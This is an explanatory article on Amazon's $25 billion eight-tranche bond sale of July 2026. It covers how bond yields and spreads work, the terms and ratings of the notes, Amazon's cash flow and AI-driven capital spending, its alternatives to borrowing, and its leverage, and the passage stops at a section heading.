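# Amazon's $25 billion bond sale of July 2026 and its widening spreads

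## What do a bond's yield and spread measure?

On 7 July 2026, Amazon borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds in eight parts, and it paid about a fifth of a percentage point in extra yield to attract investors to the longest-term ones. In the Fortune article *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*, Gerut (2026) read the weaker demand as a possible warning sign about the AI boom. Bank of America analysts, whose note Gerut quoted, also saw investors "pushing back" but thought the resistance was minor so far.

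Both readings rest on small changes in the spread, which is calculated from the bond's yield. A bond is a loan that the lender can resell. The company promises to repay a fixed sum, the principal or face value, on a certain date, the maturity. Until then it pays interest at an annual rate, the coupon. Investors often pay more or less than the face value, so they can't work out what they will earn from the coupon alone. They use the yield, which is the annual return from paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity.

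When a bond's payments are fixed, a lower price always means a higher yield. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide from the SEC, the US markets regulator, illustrates this with three ten-year bonds, each with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 4%. An investor who pays $1,000 earns 4%. One who pays $900 collects the same $40 a year, gains $100 when the bond matures, and earns 5.31%. One who pays $1,100 earns only 2.84%.

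### Amazon's 2036 note

The term sheet for the July sale, which sets out the final terms, includes a note due in 2036 with a coupon of 5.300%, a price of 99.686 and a yield of 5.341%. The price is a percentage of face value, so $1,000 of the note cost $996.86. For that the buyer gets $53 a year, in two payments of $26.50, and $1,000 in 2036. The coupons by themselves come to 5.317% of the price each year, and the $3.14 gain at maturity supplies the rest. More exactly, the yield is the rate *y* at which all the future payments, discounted back to the present, add up to the price:

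996.86 = 26.50/(1 + y/2) + 26.50/(1 + y/2)² + … + 26.50/(1 + y/2)²⁰ + 1,000/(1 + y/2)²⁰

The solution is 5.341%.

On the day of the sale, an investor could have bought a US government bond, called a Treasury, with a term of about ten years, like Amazon's note, and a yield of 4.541%. That Treasury is the note's benchmark. The spread is the difference between the two yields, which was 0.80 of a percentage point, or 80 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Bond traders write this as "T + 80". PIMCO's *Understanding Corporate Bonds* describes the spread as extra yield for taking on more credit risk than a government bond of similar maturity carries.

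About 85% of the interest on the 2036 note is interest the US government would also have had to pay. The spread is the rest, the part specific to Amazon, and it costs the company $8 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed, or $100,000 per basis point. Longer loans usually carry larger spreads. The 40-year note in the same sale, due in 2066, was priced at about 125 basis points over Treasuries, according to TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026).

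Most of the bonds that matter here pay a fixed rate like this one, but the July sale also included a floating-rate note, whose interest changes with the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* defines SOFR as a broad measure of the cost of borrowing cash overnight with Treasuries as collateral. Each business morning the New York Fed publishes the median rate on such loans, weighted by loan size. Trading Economics' *United States Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR)* gives a rate of 3.65% for 5 February 2026. At that rate, a note paying SOFR plus 50 basis points, for example, would yield 4.15% a year. Its payments would rise or fall with SOFR, but the margin over SOFR would stay fixed for the life of the note.

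### Credit ratings, and what else the spread pays for

Amazon could default, meaning fail to pay its lenders on time or in full, a risk that lenders to the US government hardly worry about. Credit rating agencies publish opinions on how large that risk is. S&P Global Ratings grades borrowers from AAA down to D, the grade for those already in default. The scale in Moody's *Credit ratings* runs from Aaa to C, with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to rank borrowers within a letter grade. A British government guidance page, *INTM524040*, lists the two scales side by side. Amazon has S&P's third-highest rating, AA, and Moody's fifth-highest, A1. (Gerut attributes each rating to the wrong agency.) Both are well above the bottom of investment grade, the range in which the agencies regard default as unlikely, which extends down to the tenth-highest rating on each scale, BBB- at S&P and Baa3 at Moody's.

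The agencies' wording differs more than you might expect from a gap of two rungs. S&P says an AA borrower has a very strong capacity to meet its commitments, while Moody's calls bonds in its A category "upper medium-grade".

Most of the 80-point spread on the 2036 note probably compensates investors for something other than expected losses from default. Of the companies S&P rated BBB, six rungs below Amazon's AA, 0.91% defaulted within three years, or about 0.3% a year. If bondholders lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, the average loss on BBB debt is about 18 basis points a year, and the loss on AA debt should be lower. The comparison is rough, because a company has much more time to slide down the rating scale in ten years than in three.

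Part of the spread presumably compensates investors for uncertainty about losses from default, since they want more than the average loss for bearing the risk of a bad outcome. Another part compensates them for what the SEC calls liquidity risk, the chance that a holder who needs to sell won't get a fair price. And if several companies offer many similar bonds at once, investors who already own plenty may want a higher yield before they buy more. A spread can therefore widen even if the borrower's ability to repay hasn't changed, and investors can't tell from the spread alone which of these causes moved it.

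### Why a wider spread lowers the price of an existing bond

When Amazon sells a new bond, it receives the buyers' money. Investors then trade the bond among themselves in the secondary market. Amazon gets nothing from those trades, and it owes the same coupons whatever the bond's price. A fall in the price of its old bonds hurts their holders and also affects Amazon's next sale, because investors will not buy a new bond if an old one offers a higher yield.

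Suppose investors who accepted a spread of 80 basis points on the 2036 note later want 90. Because the coupon is fixed, the price must fall. With the Treasury yield still at 4.541%, the note must now yield 5.441%, and the equation above gives a price of about $989.24. A holder who paid $996.86 has lost $7.62, or just under 0.8%.

A bond's duration (strictly, its modified duration) is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. *Brush Up on Bonds*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, gives the example of a bond with a duration of 10, which loses about 10% when rates rise by one point. Amazon's 2036 note has ten years to run but a duration of about 7.7, because its holder gets some of the money back early through the coupons. The new 30-year note has a duration of about 13.6. Ten extra basis points of spread therefore lower the price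 of the ten-year note by about 0.8% and the 30-year by about 1.4%, which is one reason investors care most about spreads on the longest bonds.

The shortcut is less exact for large moves. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives the example of a $1,000 Treasury with a 3% coupon and nine years left. If market rates rise from 3% to 4%, its price falls to $925, and if they fall to 2%, its price rises to $1,082. The estimate from duration is a change of about $78 in either direction. For changes of 10 or 20 basis points, like those in July, the error is too small to matter.

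A bondholder loses the same amount from a given rise in yield whether it comes from the Treasury yield or the spread, and on 7 July both rose. Gerut reports Bank of America figures showing that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 8 basis points that day, while the spreads of the hyperscalers (the companies that run very large data centers, among them Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) widened by 6 to 15. For a ten-year hyperscaler bond in that range, the yield would have risen by 14 to 23 basis points and the price would have fallen by roughly 1.1% to 1.8%. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* describes 30-year Treasury yields and 30-year hyperscaler spreads rising together from late June. When a company's borrowing costs are reported to have gone up, part of the increase may therefore come from higher interest rates for every borrower, and only the rest from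 the company itself.

Investors who hold the bond until it matures still receive every coupon and the full principal, as long as Amazon pays. The paper loss becomes real only for investors who sell before then, perhaps to buy a newer bond.

### Three meanings of "wider spreads"

Accounts of the July sale use "wider spreads" for three different comparisons.

A new bond can have a wider spread than the same company's existing bonds. This gap, called the new-issue concession, induces investors to buy a large amount of new debt in one day. Gerut's figure of 18 to 21 basis points on Amazon's longest bonds is a new-issue concession.

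A company's new bond can also have a wider spread than bonds it sold months or years earlier. That difference reflects everything that has happened to the market and the company since then. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which found that the median spread rose from 30 basis points in 2025 to 40 in 2026 on maturities of two to four years, and from 50 to 60 on maturities of five to seven years. These medians pool four companies with different credit ratings, so some of the rise could come from a change in which of them borrowed. Measuring the change for Amazon alone requires comparing its new bonds with its earlier bonds of similar maturity.

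A company can sell a new bond with no concession and still pay a wider spread than it did a year earlier if the spreads on its existing bonds have already widened. BNY notes that those spreads typically widen as investors come to expect more borrowing from the company.

Finally, existing bonds can trade at wider spreads than they did the day before. This involves no new borrowing, only a fall in the value of bonds that investors already own. Bank of America's range of 6 to 15 basis points is a measure of this kind of widening. *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives figures for individual bonds from Trace, the system that records US corporate bond trades. The spread on an Alphabet bond due in 2066 widened by about 12 basis points to 98. The spread on an Amazon bond due in 2046 widened by about 21 to 97, well above Bank of America's range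 for the group. A 20-year bond has a duration of around 11.7, so holders of that Amazon bond lost roughly 2.4% in a day from the wider spread alone. John Lloyd, who manages credit investments at Janus Henderson, said investors were selling old bonds to make room for the new ones, much as people sell one house to buy another. He did not think the companies' credit had weakened.

The extra spread a new bond offers over an existing one depends on when the existing bond's spread is measured. Amazon sold its new 20-year note at a spread of 100 basis points. That was about 24 basis points more than the 2046 bond's spread of about 76 before its price fell that day, but only 3 more than the 97 at which it traded after investors had sold it. Andrzej Skiba, who runs US fixed income at the fund manager BlueBay, expected the premium over existing bonds to be 10 to 15 basis points for the sale as a whole.

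## What did Amazon sell on 7 July 2026?

The 10-year and 20-year notes were two of the sale's eight tranches, each a separate bond with its own maturity and interest rate. This lets Amazon borrow both from investors who want their money back in three years and from those who want income for 40. Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) gives the size and spread of each tranche. The last column of the table is the size multiplied by the spread, which is the amount Amazon pays each year on top of the benchmark rate.

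| Due | Term | Interest | Size | Spread (basis points) | Yearly cost of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years | Floating | $0.75 billion | SOFR + 58 | $4 million |
| 2029 | 3 years | Fixed | $3.5 billion | T + 40 | $14 million |
| 2031 | 5 years | Fixed | $4.25 billion | T + 55 | $23 million |
| 2033 | 7 years | Fixed | $3 billion | T + 70 | $21 million |
| 2036 | 10 years | Fixed | $4.5 billion | T + 80 | $36 million |
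| 2046 | 20 years | Fixed | $2.75 billion | T + 100 | $28 million |
| 2056 | 30 years | Fixed | $4 billion | T + 110 | $44 million |
| 2066 | 40 years | Fixed | $2.25 billion | T + 125 | $28 million |

The seven fixed-rate notes total $24.25 billion. Their coupons run from 4.60% on the shortest to 6.25% on the longest, going by the range in The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering* (2026). About half of that difference comes from Amazon's spread over Treasuries, which is 85 basis points wider on the 40-year note than on the three-year. The other 80 or so basis points reflect the higher yields on longer Treasuries. No Treasury runs beyond 30 years, so bankers normally price 30-year and 40-year notes against the same one. If they did so here, the 15-basis-point difference between the two spreads is the extra yield investors get for lending to Amazon for ten more years.

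Amazon will pay about $1.31 billion a year in interest on the fixed-rate notes, an average rate of 5.4%. The spreads account for $194 million of that. The average spread, weighted by the size of each note, is 80 basis points, the same as on the 10-year note.

The floating-rate note pays 58 basis points over SOFR, while the fixed-rate note of the same maturity was priced at 40 basis points over the three-year Treasury yield. Amazon is no likelier to default on one than on the other. An investor can exchange fixed payments for floating ones through an interest rate swap. If the two notes are worth the same after such an exchange, the fixed rate that the swap market offers in return for three years of SOFR must be about 18 basis points below the three-year Treasury yield. Swap rates have been lower than Treasury yields for years, so the gap between the two margins probably has nothing to do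 with Amazon.

Amazon must repay $16 billion by 2036 and the remaining $9 billion, or 36%, after 20 years or more. The average term, weighted by size, is 14.6 years. TwentyFour Asset Management calculates in *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) that 41% of the bonds hyperscalers issued in 2025 and 2026 mature in more than 15 years, compared with 16% for a broad index of US corporate bonds. Amazon's 36% is slightly below the hyperscaler figure, but its three longest notes still account for half of what it pays in spread, about $100 million a year.

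### Ranking, redemption and ratings

Amazon's bondholders have no claim on any particular warehouse or data center. TechInformed reports that, according to the filing, the company's November 2025 notes were unsecured and unsubordinated and ranked equally with its existing senior debt. "Unsecured" means that Amazon pledged no assets as collateral, and "unsubordinated" means that the holders haven't agreed to wait until other lenders are paid. In a bankruptcy, they would share whatever was left after any secured lenders were paid, in proportion to what Amazon owed them. The July notes' ratings are consistent with the same ranking, because they match Amazon's own ratings and agencies usually rate subordinated debt lower.

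The November filing also lets Amazon redeem some or all of the notes before they mature, on standard terms. For investment-grade bonds, these terms usually include a "make-whole" price. Until shortly before maturity, a company that redeems early must pay the face value or the present value of the remaining payments, whichever is higher. The discount rate used for the present value is only slightly above the Treasury yield. Suppose the ten-year Treasury yield fell by one percentage point just after the July sale, and the discount rate was 15 basis points above the new yield. Amazon would have to pay about $1,134 for every $1,000 of the 2036 note, which would trade at about $1,077 if its spread stayed at 80 basis points.

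With a make-whole clause like that, Amazon could save money by redeeming the note and borrowing again only if its spread fell below 15 basis points. A homeowner with an ordinary American mortgage can refinance when rates fall, but a company with make-whole bonds is largely stuck with the spread it accepted when it sold them.

Barclays, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley managed the sale as joint book-running managers. They collected investors' orders, advised on the spread and decided how many notes each investor got. Buyers paid for their notes and received them on 9 July, two business days after pricing.

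Of the three large rating agencies, Moody's rates the notes A1, S&P rates them AA, and Fitch rates them AA-, one grade below S&P's rating. Fitch's outlook is stable, which means it doesn't expect to change the rating soon. Gerut prints A1 as "S1", which is not a grade at either Moody's or S&P.

### What is the money for?

Amazon said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", which according to TTNews may include repaying debt, acquisitions and capital expenditure. *Amazon aims to raise USD 25 billion from bond sale* (Sophia and Anand, 2026) reports a slightly more specific statement from an Amazon spokesperson, who said the money would go to future capital expenditure and debts about to fall due. The phrase "general corporate purposes" commits Amazon to very little. The November filing used it too, with a list of possible uses that also included working capital and share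 buybacks.

Most of the press described the sale as AI funding. Sophia and Anand called it part of Amazon's "latest push to fund its hefty AI investments". For Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, the purpose was to bankroll a $200 billion AI infrastructure program. (Stanciuc also calls it Amazon's biggest sale of the year, but the dollar sale in March was $37 billion.)

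The two descriptions are compatible, because money is interchangeable. If Amazon used all $25 billion to repay old bonds, it would have $25 billion more of its own cash for data centers. The press was probably right that Amazon borrowed this much because of its AI spending, though nothing obliges it to spend the money that way. On the second-quarter results call, chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky brought up the year's bond sales while explaining how Amazon would "fund this growth that we're seeing in AWS", its cloud computing business, in remarks quoted by The DESK.

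The wording has a practical advantage for bondholders because they are lending to all of Amazon, including its shops and advertising business, and Amazon owes them the same payments whether or not the new data centers make money. By contrast, Meta announced around the end of July that it would finance a data center in Texas through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow for it. Lenders to such a company depend much more on the project itself for repayment, unless the parent guarantees the debt.

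### Why was it a surprise?

Gerut quotes Bank of America calling the sale a "surprise" but doesn't explain what the bank had expected. Size alone can't explain the surprise, because this was the seventh time in 2026 that a technology company had raised at least $25 billion in one bond sale, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Webull (2026).

Investors also knew that the hyperscalers would borrow more. In February the Swiss bank UBS estimated that their public debt sales could reach $240 billion that year, according to Kitco's *UBS lifts forecast for big tech bond sales this year* (2026). John Servidea of JPMorgan, which led Amazon's March sale, told Tracy (2026) that month that "a realistic expectation would be that at some point there's more". Amazon was likely to be one of the borrowers. Alphabet had recently announced that it would raise $84.75 billion from shareholders, but Amazon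 and Meta have relied mainly on debt, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026).

In March, Bank of America raised its forecast for hyperscaler bond sales in 2026 from $140 billion to $175 billion, as Tracy reports. According to RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026), the companies had already sold about $110 billion, and the bank expected another $65 billion by the end of the year: about $30 billion from Meta, $20 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Alphabet. Those three amounts total $65 billion, so the forecast included no further sales by Amazon.

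Amazon had just raised about $54 billion in dollars and euros, and the bank apparently thought it was finished selling bonds for the year. The bank hadn't expected the $54 billion sale either. RTTNews reports that earlier forecasts had left that sale out, and links it to Amazon's investment in OpenAI.

By 7 July the hyperscalers had sold about $194 billion of bonds, according to both Bank of America and Murugaboopathy. Without Amazon's $25 billion, the total would have been about $169 billion, still within the March forecast, with almost half the year left. The bank may well have revised its numbers since March, because Amazon sold bonds in Swiss francs in May and in Canadian dollars in June. But those sales could also have suggested that Amazon was borrowing what it needed abroad and would not sell more dollar bonds for a while.

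The date may have added to the surprise, because companies often sell bonds soon after reporting results, when buyers have fresh accounts to look at. Amazon (2026) was to discuss its second-quarter results on 30 July, 23 days after the sale, so anyone who expected it to follow that practice would have been waiting for August. Investors had to decide whether to lend for up to 40 years on the basis of accounts that ended in March. The second-quarter results turned out to be strong, with operating income of $27.5 billion, 43% more than a year earlier. Investors had also bought $25 billion of dollar bonds from Nvidia and another $25 billion from SpaceX in June.

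### The promise of a pause

TTNews reported, citing people with knowledge of the deal, that the sale completed Amazon's dollar funding needs for 2026. They said any further sale in dollars would be "opportunistic", meaning that Amazon might still borrow if the terms were attractive but wouldn't have to.

The message was useful to the banks, regardless of who passed it on, because investors who expect another large Amazon sale in the autumn have a reason to wait for it or to ask for a wider spread now. That reason is weaker if Amazon has finished selling bonds for the year.

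The commitment was weak because it came from anonymous sources and covered only dollar debt, when Amazon had already borrowed in three other currencies since March. Investing.com left out both the currency limit and the exception, reporting that Amazon had signaled no additional debt for the rest of 2026. Three weeks later, Olsavsky said on the record that Amazon would "continue to look at all the options", which was less definite than either account.

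The statement did not reassure Bank of America, whose note said that the deal should add "even more uncertainty" to the outlook for hyperscaler and AI bond supply. That reaction is understandable, because the bank's March list included no further Amazon sale. The statement also applied to only one company, for less than six months. In forecasts reported by Murugaboopathy, Goldman Sachs expected the five hyperscalers to sell roughly $250 billion of bonds in 2026, about $56 billion more than the total as of 7 July, and $400 billion in 2027.

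## Why does a company as profitable as Amazon need to borrow?

Amazon's latest accounts at the time of the July bond sale covered the twelve months to 31 March 2026. Amazon (2026) reported a net profit of $90.8 billion and operating cash flow of $148.5 billion, which is the cash its businesses brought in after paying staff, suppliers, rent, interest and tax. It spent $147.3 billion on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment, after subtracting incentives and the money it got from selling old equipment. That left free cash flow of $1.2 billion, down from $25.9 billion a year earlier, because capital expenditure had grown by $59.3 billion while operating cash flow had grown by only $34.6 billion.

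A company can report high profits while running out of cash because accountants spread the cost of a building or a server over the years the company uses it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon paid $43.2 billion for property and equipment but deducted only $12.8 billion of depreciation from its profit. The quarter's profit also included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in the AI developer Anthropic, but those gains brought in no cash.

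Even the $1.2 billion makes Amazon's finances look somewhat better than they were, because free cash flow counts equipment only once Amazon has paid for it. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the SEC, shows that its unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by $17.0 billion over the same twelve months. If Amazon had paid on delivery, its free cash flow would have been about minus $15.7 billion.

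In February, Amazon (2026) announced that it would invest about $200 billion in 2026, 56% more than the $128.3 billion it spent in 2025. (The $131 billion sometimes given for 2025 does not subtract the incentives and equipment sales.) If operating cash flow had stayed at $148.5 billion, planned spending would have exceeded it by about $51 billion.

Amazon could have paid for a year of building out of its savings, but it chose to borrow and keep them. On 31 March, it held $143.1 billion in cash and securities, more than its long-term debt of $122.6 billion. Without the $53.4 billion it had raised from bonds that month, it would have held about $90 billion. That is still more than the gap, though Amazon also owed $124.7 billion in accounts payable, mostly to suppliers.

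### Why faster growth uses up cash

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on the April results call that AWS has to pay for its sites, electricity supply and equipment six months to two years before customers start paying to use them, according to MarketBeat. The faster AWS grows, the more it spends on capacity that isn't earning anything yet.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on data centers and, starting a year later, collects $4 billion a year from them for five years, or $20 billion in total. If it spends $10 billion every year, it spends $10 billion more than it collects in the first year, $6 billion more in the second and $2 billion more in the third. From the fourth year, it collects more than it spends. But if it raises its spending by 50% a year, the shortfall grows to about $15 billion in the fourth year and $23 billion in the sixth, although each data center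 is as profitable as before.

If spending grows at a steady rate, the deficit lasts as long as that rate is higher than the annual return on the investments, about 29% in this example. Amazon's capital expenditure grew by 67% in the year to March, and hardly any business could earn a high enough return to keep up with that.

In the first quarter, AWS had operating income of $14.2 billion, or $21.4 billion before depreciation, but it added $41.5 billion of property and equipment. In its April letter to shareholders, Amazon (2026) wrote that rapid growth in AWS's early years had also raised capital expenditure and reduced free cash flow, and that a senior leader asked at a 2014 planning review, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?"

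The weakness in Jassy's argument is that a company making bad investments would report the same deficits for the first few years, so investors can't use free cash flow to tell good investments from bad ones. Custom 
commitments are better evidence. At the end of March, AWS had a backlog of $364 billion in signed contracts for services it hadn't yet delivered. Converge Digest (2026) notes that this excluded a commitment of more than $100 billion that Anthropic had just made. Jassy also said that customer commitments covered a substantial part of the year's AWS spending.

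### The gap grew after the sale

The next two sets of results supported what Jassy had said about growth, but the cash deficit also grew. The table shows twelve-month totals in billions of dollars.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure, net | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
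| June 2026 | about 161 | about 169 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

On 30 July, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales had grown by 37% in the second quarter, up from 28% in the first. The backlog was $496 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of the results call. Amazon also raised its estimate of 2026 capital expenditure from $200 billion to $220 billion. Analysts had expected an average of $206.1 billion, according to forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026).

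The reason for the $20 billion increase in spending matters to lenders. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy attributed it to higher memory costs and said Amazon still wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand. S&P Global says management attributed it mainly to continued investment in AI infrastructure. If memory prices explain most of the increase, Amazon is paying more for roughly the same number of servers, and the extra spending will bring in little extra revenue unless customers pay higher prices too.

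Amazon (2026) reported its latest available results, for the third quarter, on 29 October. AWS sales grew by 39.3%, the fastest in nearly five years, and AWS operating income rose by 55% to $17.8 billion. Amazon's total operating income was $28.1 billion, or 13.9% of sales, its highest margin ever. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that the company forecast operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion for the fourth quarter. But the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, which D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) attributes partly to worry about how fast Amazon was burning cash.

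Amazon's capital expenditure was $75.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's account of the earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). That brings the nine-month total to about $173 billion. Jassy kept the full-year estimate at $220 billion, which leaves about $47 billion for the fourth quarter. Amazon will exceed that estimate unless spending falls by more than a third in the fourth quarter.

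Jassy doesn't expect the deficit to end soon. Amazon told investors that capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027, and he forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He also said that Amazon could afford the plan. The backlog had reached $578 billion when he made these comments.

### Was the March money for OpenAI?

Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the first quarter. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) described the March bond sale as part of the fundraising for that stake, and Bank of America made the same connection. But Amazon said in its filing that the March notes were for "general corporate purposes" and that it expected to pay for the OpenAI investment "with cash on hand".

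Amazon's cash at the end of March included the money from the bonds. In the first quarter, its capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow by $17.2 billion, and the OpenAI investment increased the shortfall to about $32 billion. As the press reported, OpenAI was part of the reason for borrowing, but the investment equaled only a little over a quarter of what Amazon raised in March, and no particular bond paid for it.

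More of these payments may follow. Amazon has agreed to buy another $35 billion of OpenAI shares if OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists on a US stock exchange. The commitment lapses if Amazon hasn't invested the money by the end of 2028. After the first quarter ended, Amazon also put another $5 billion into Anthropic and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available as it delivers computing capacity. None of these investments count as capital expenditure, so they aren't deducted when calculating free cash flow.

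These deals also make the backlog weaker evidence than it looks. In the first quarter OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion commitment to AWS. If the full $138 billion is in the March backlog, OpenAI accounts for 38% of it. OpenAI and Anthropic will pay AWS partly with money raised from investors, including Amazon, which is one of the largest. If either company ran short of money, Amazon could lose both a customer and much of its investment.

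### How much had Amazon borrowed by July?

Gerut reports that Bank of America put Amazon's borrowing for the year at $92 billion after the July sale, more than Alphabet, Meta or Oracle had borrowed. Amazon's individual sales add up to almost exactly that total.

| Date priced | Currency | Amount | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | US dollars | $37 billion | $37.0 billion |
| 11 March | Euros | €14.5 billion | $16.8 billion |
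| 12 May | Swiss francs | 2.82 billion francs | $3.6 billion |
| 8 June | Canadian dollars | C$14 billion | about $10 billion |
| 7 July | US dollars | $25 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Total | | | about $92.4 billion |

The Swiss figures are from Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026), and the dollar value of the Canadian sale is from Stanciuc's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (2026). When Amazon began selling its first sterling bonds in September, The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026) still put the total up to then at just over $92 billion.

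A third of the money came from outside the dollar market. MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) lists three advantages of the two-currency sale in March: more buyers, less reliance on any one group of them, and some protection from swings in the dollar. Other technology companies were doing the same. A trader quoted in Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) said the five largest had issued more investment-grade debt in euros in the first quarter than in all previous years combined.

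Foreign debt can look cheaper than it is. The ten-year part of the Canadian sale pays 4.350%, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Amazon raises C$14B in record-setting Canadian maple bonds* (2026), while the ten-year U.S. dollar note Amazon sold a month later pays 5.300%. Most of that difference reflects lower interest rates in Canada, and Amazon would lose most of it if it used a currency swap to convert the debt to U.S. dollars. It can leave some foreign debt unswapped because it has large businesses abroad. If the euro rises, its euro bonds cost more to repay in dollars, but its European operations are worth more too. Amazon treats the March euro notes as a hedge for this reason.

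The running total also suggests why Amazon borrowed again in July. Based on its February plan and March accounts, it needed $74 billion: about $51 billion to cover the gap between capital expenditure and operating cash flow, $20 billion for investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $3 billion to repay debt due within a year. It had borrowed about $67 billion by the end of June. The July sale brought its borrowing to about $18 billion more than it needed, and that excess is roughly half of what it might still owe for OpenAI shares. This estimate is rough because operating cash flow has been growing, but it shows that Amazon is borrowing about as much as it expects to need so that it doesn't have to run down its savings.

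### What else could Amazon have done?

Amazon could have sold new shares, as Alphabet did in June when it raised $85 billion. That was Alphabet's first share sale since 2005 (Hoffman, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market*). Lenders like share sales because the company never has to repay shareholders' money, and that money absorbs losses before lenders' money does. But existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company.

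If Amazon had raised the July money by selling shares at $250 each, it would have issued 100 million of them, giving the new shareholders about 0.9% of the company. Their share of the past year's profit would have been about $0.8 billion. Interest on the July notes costs around $1.3 billion a year, or just over $1 billion after the tax deduction, so selling shares would have been slightly cheaper at first. But the interest is fixed, while the new shareholders' claim would have grown with profits and never ended. Debt will cost Amazon's owners much less if Jassy is right about AWS, but if he is wrong, they would have been better off sharing the risk with new shareholders.

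Meta has kept some of its large data center investments off its balance sheet, usually through special purpose vehicles like the one for its Texas data center. Lenders to such a vehicle generally want a higher yield than on Meta's own bonds, and Meta's shareholders bear that cost through the payments Meta makes to use the building. In return, shareholders get less debt on Meta's balance sheet and possibly a way out if Meta no longer wants the building. Meta's ordinary bondholders are less exposed if the project fails, but only to the extent that Meta hasn't guaranteed the debt or promised to keep paying.

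Leasing works in a similar way. The landlord pays for the building and recovers the cost, with a profit, through the rent. Amazon saves cash at the start but has to pay the rent whether or not it fills the data center, so to a lender a long lease is much like debt. At the end of March, Amazon had $104.9 billion of lease liabilities, not far short of its long-term debt. It had signed another $106.3 billion of leases that hadn't started and weren't yet on its balance sheet.

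Amazon also had $50 billion of unused short-term borrowing capacity from bank credit lines and commercial paper (company loans that last up to about a year). Short-term borrowing works well for bills that fall due before the cash arrives, but it is a poor fit for data centers, which earn money for more than 30 years, according to VectorShift's summary of the July call. If Amazon funded them this way, it would have to keep finding new lenders during that time.

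Finally, Amazon could have built more slowly. Lenders would have liked this, at least at first, because Amazon would have had less debt and more cash. But shareholders would have lost the profit on whatever customers bought from a competitor instead, which could have been a lot because demand exceeded capacity. Amazon can still slow down somewhat later, because most of its open purchase orders can be canceled in whole or in part.

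Amazon's freedom to cut capital expenditure gives bondholders some protection. If it cut that spending to the 2024 level of about $78 billion and kept the operating cash flow it reported in October, it would have about $90 billion a year to repay debt. But Amazon would probably make such a cut only if demand for AI had collapsed, and then operating cash flow would fall too. It would still owe rent on its leases and payments under long-term contracts, including $103.8 billion of purchase commitments that it can't cancel.

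### How heavy is the debt?

IFR put Amazon's borrowings at $58 billion at the end of October 2025. A $15 billion sale in November and the much larger one in March took them to $122 billion, and after July they were about $160 billion. IFR notes that Amazon had previously spent several years paying down what it borrowed in the 2010s.

Rating agencies judge a company's debt mainly by its leverage, the ratio of debt to the earnings available to service it. In the year to March, Amazon's operating income before depreciation and amortization was about $156 billion, so $160 billion of debt is roughly one year's earnings. Agencies usually count leases as well. Adding Amazon's lease liabilities and the $8.5 billion it owes under similar arrangements for warehouses and data centers raises the ratio to about 1.8. Each agency makes its own adjustments, so published ratios will differ somewhat.

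Interest isn't a strain either. Even if Amazon paid 5% on all $160 billion, the bill would be $8 billion a year, less than a tenth of its operating income.

The agencies' ratings are consistent with these figures. Even Moody's A1, the lowest of the three, is five rungs above the bottom of investment grade, and Fitch's stable outlook suggests it expected that Amazon could carry the extra debt. The agencies could change their view if debt keeps growing faster than cash flow. Amazon's debt nearly tripled in nine months, while its operating cash flow was growing by about 30% a year. Amazon warned in its first-quarter filing that borrowing more could raise its future borrowing costs.

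Many loans include financial covenants, which are promises to keep debt or interest below a certain multiple of earnings. Amazon's notes have none, so they don't limit how much the company can borrow. Investors who thought it was borrowing too much in July could only ask for a higher yield or refuse to buy.

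## How was the extra yield set, and how weak was demand?

Within a few hours on 7 July, investors ordered far more bonds than Amazon was selling, withdrew about a third of those orders when the banks lowered the spread, and still got an unusually high yield on the bonds they bought.

### From price talk to final spread

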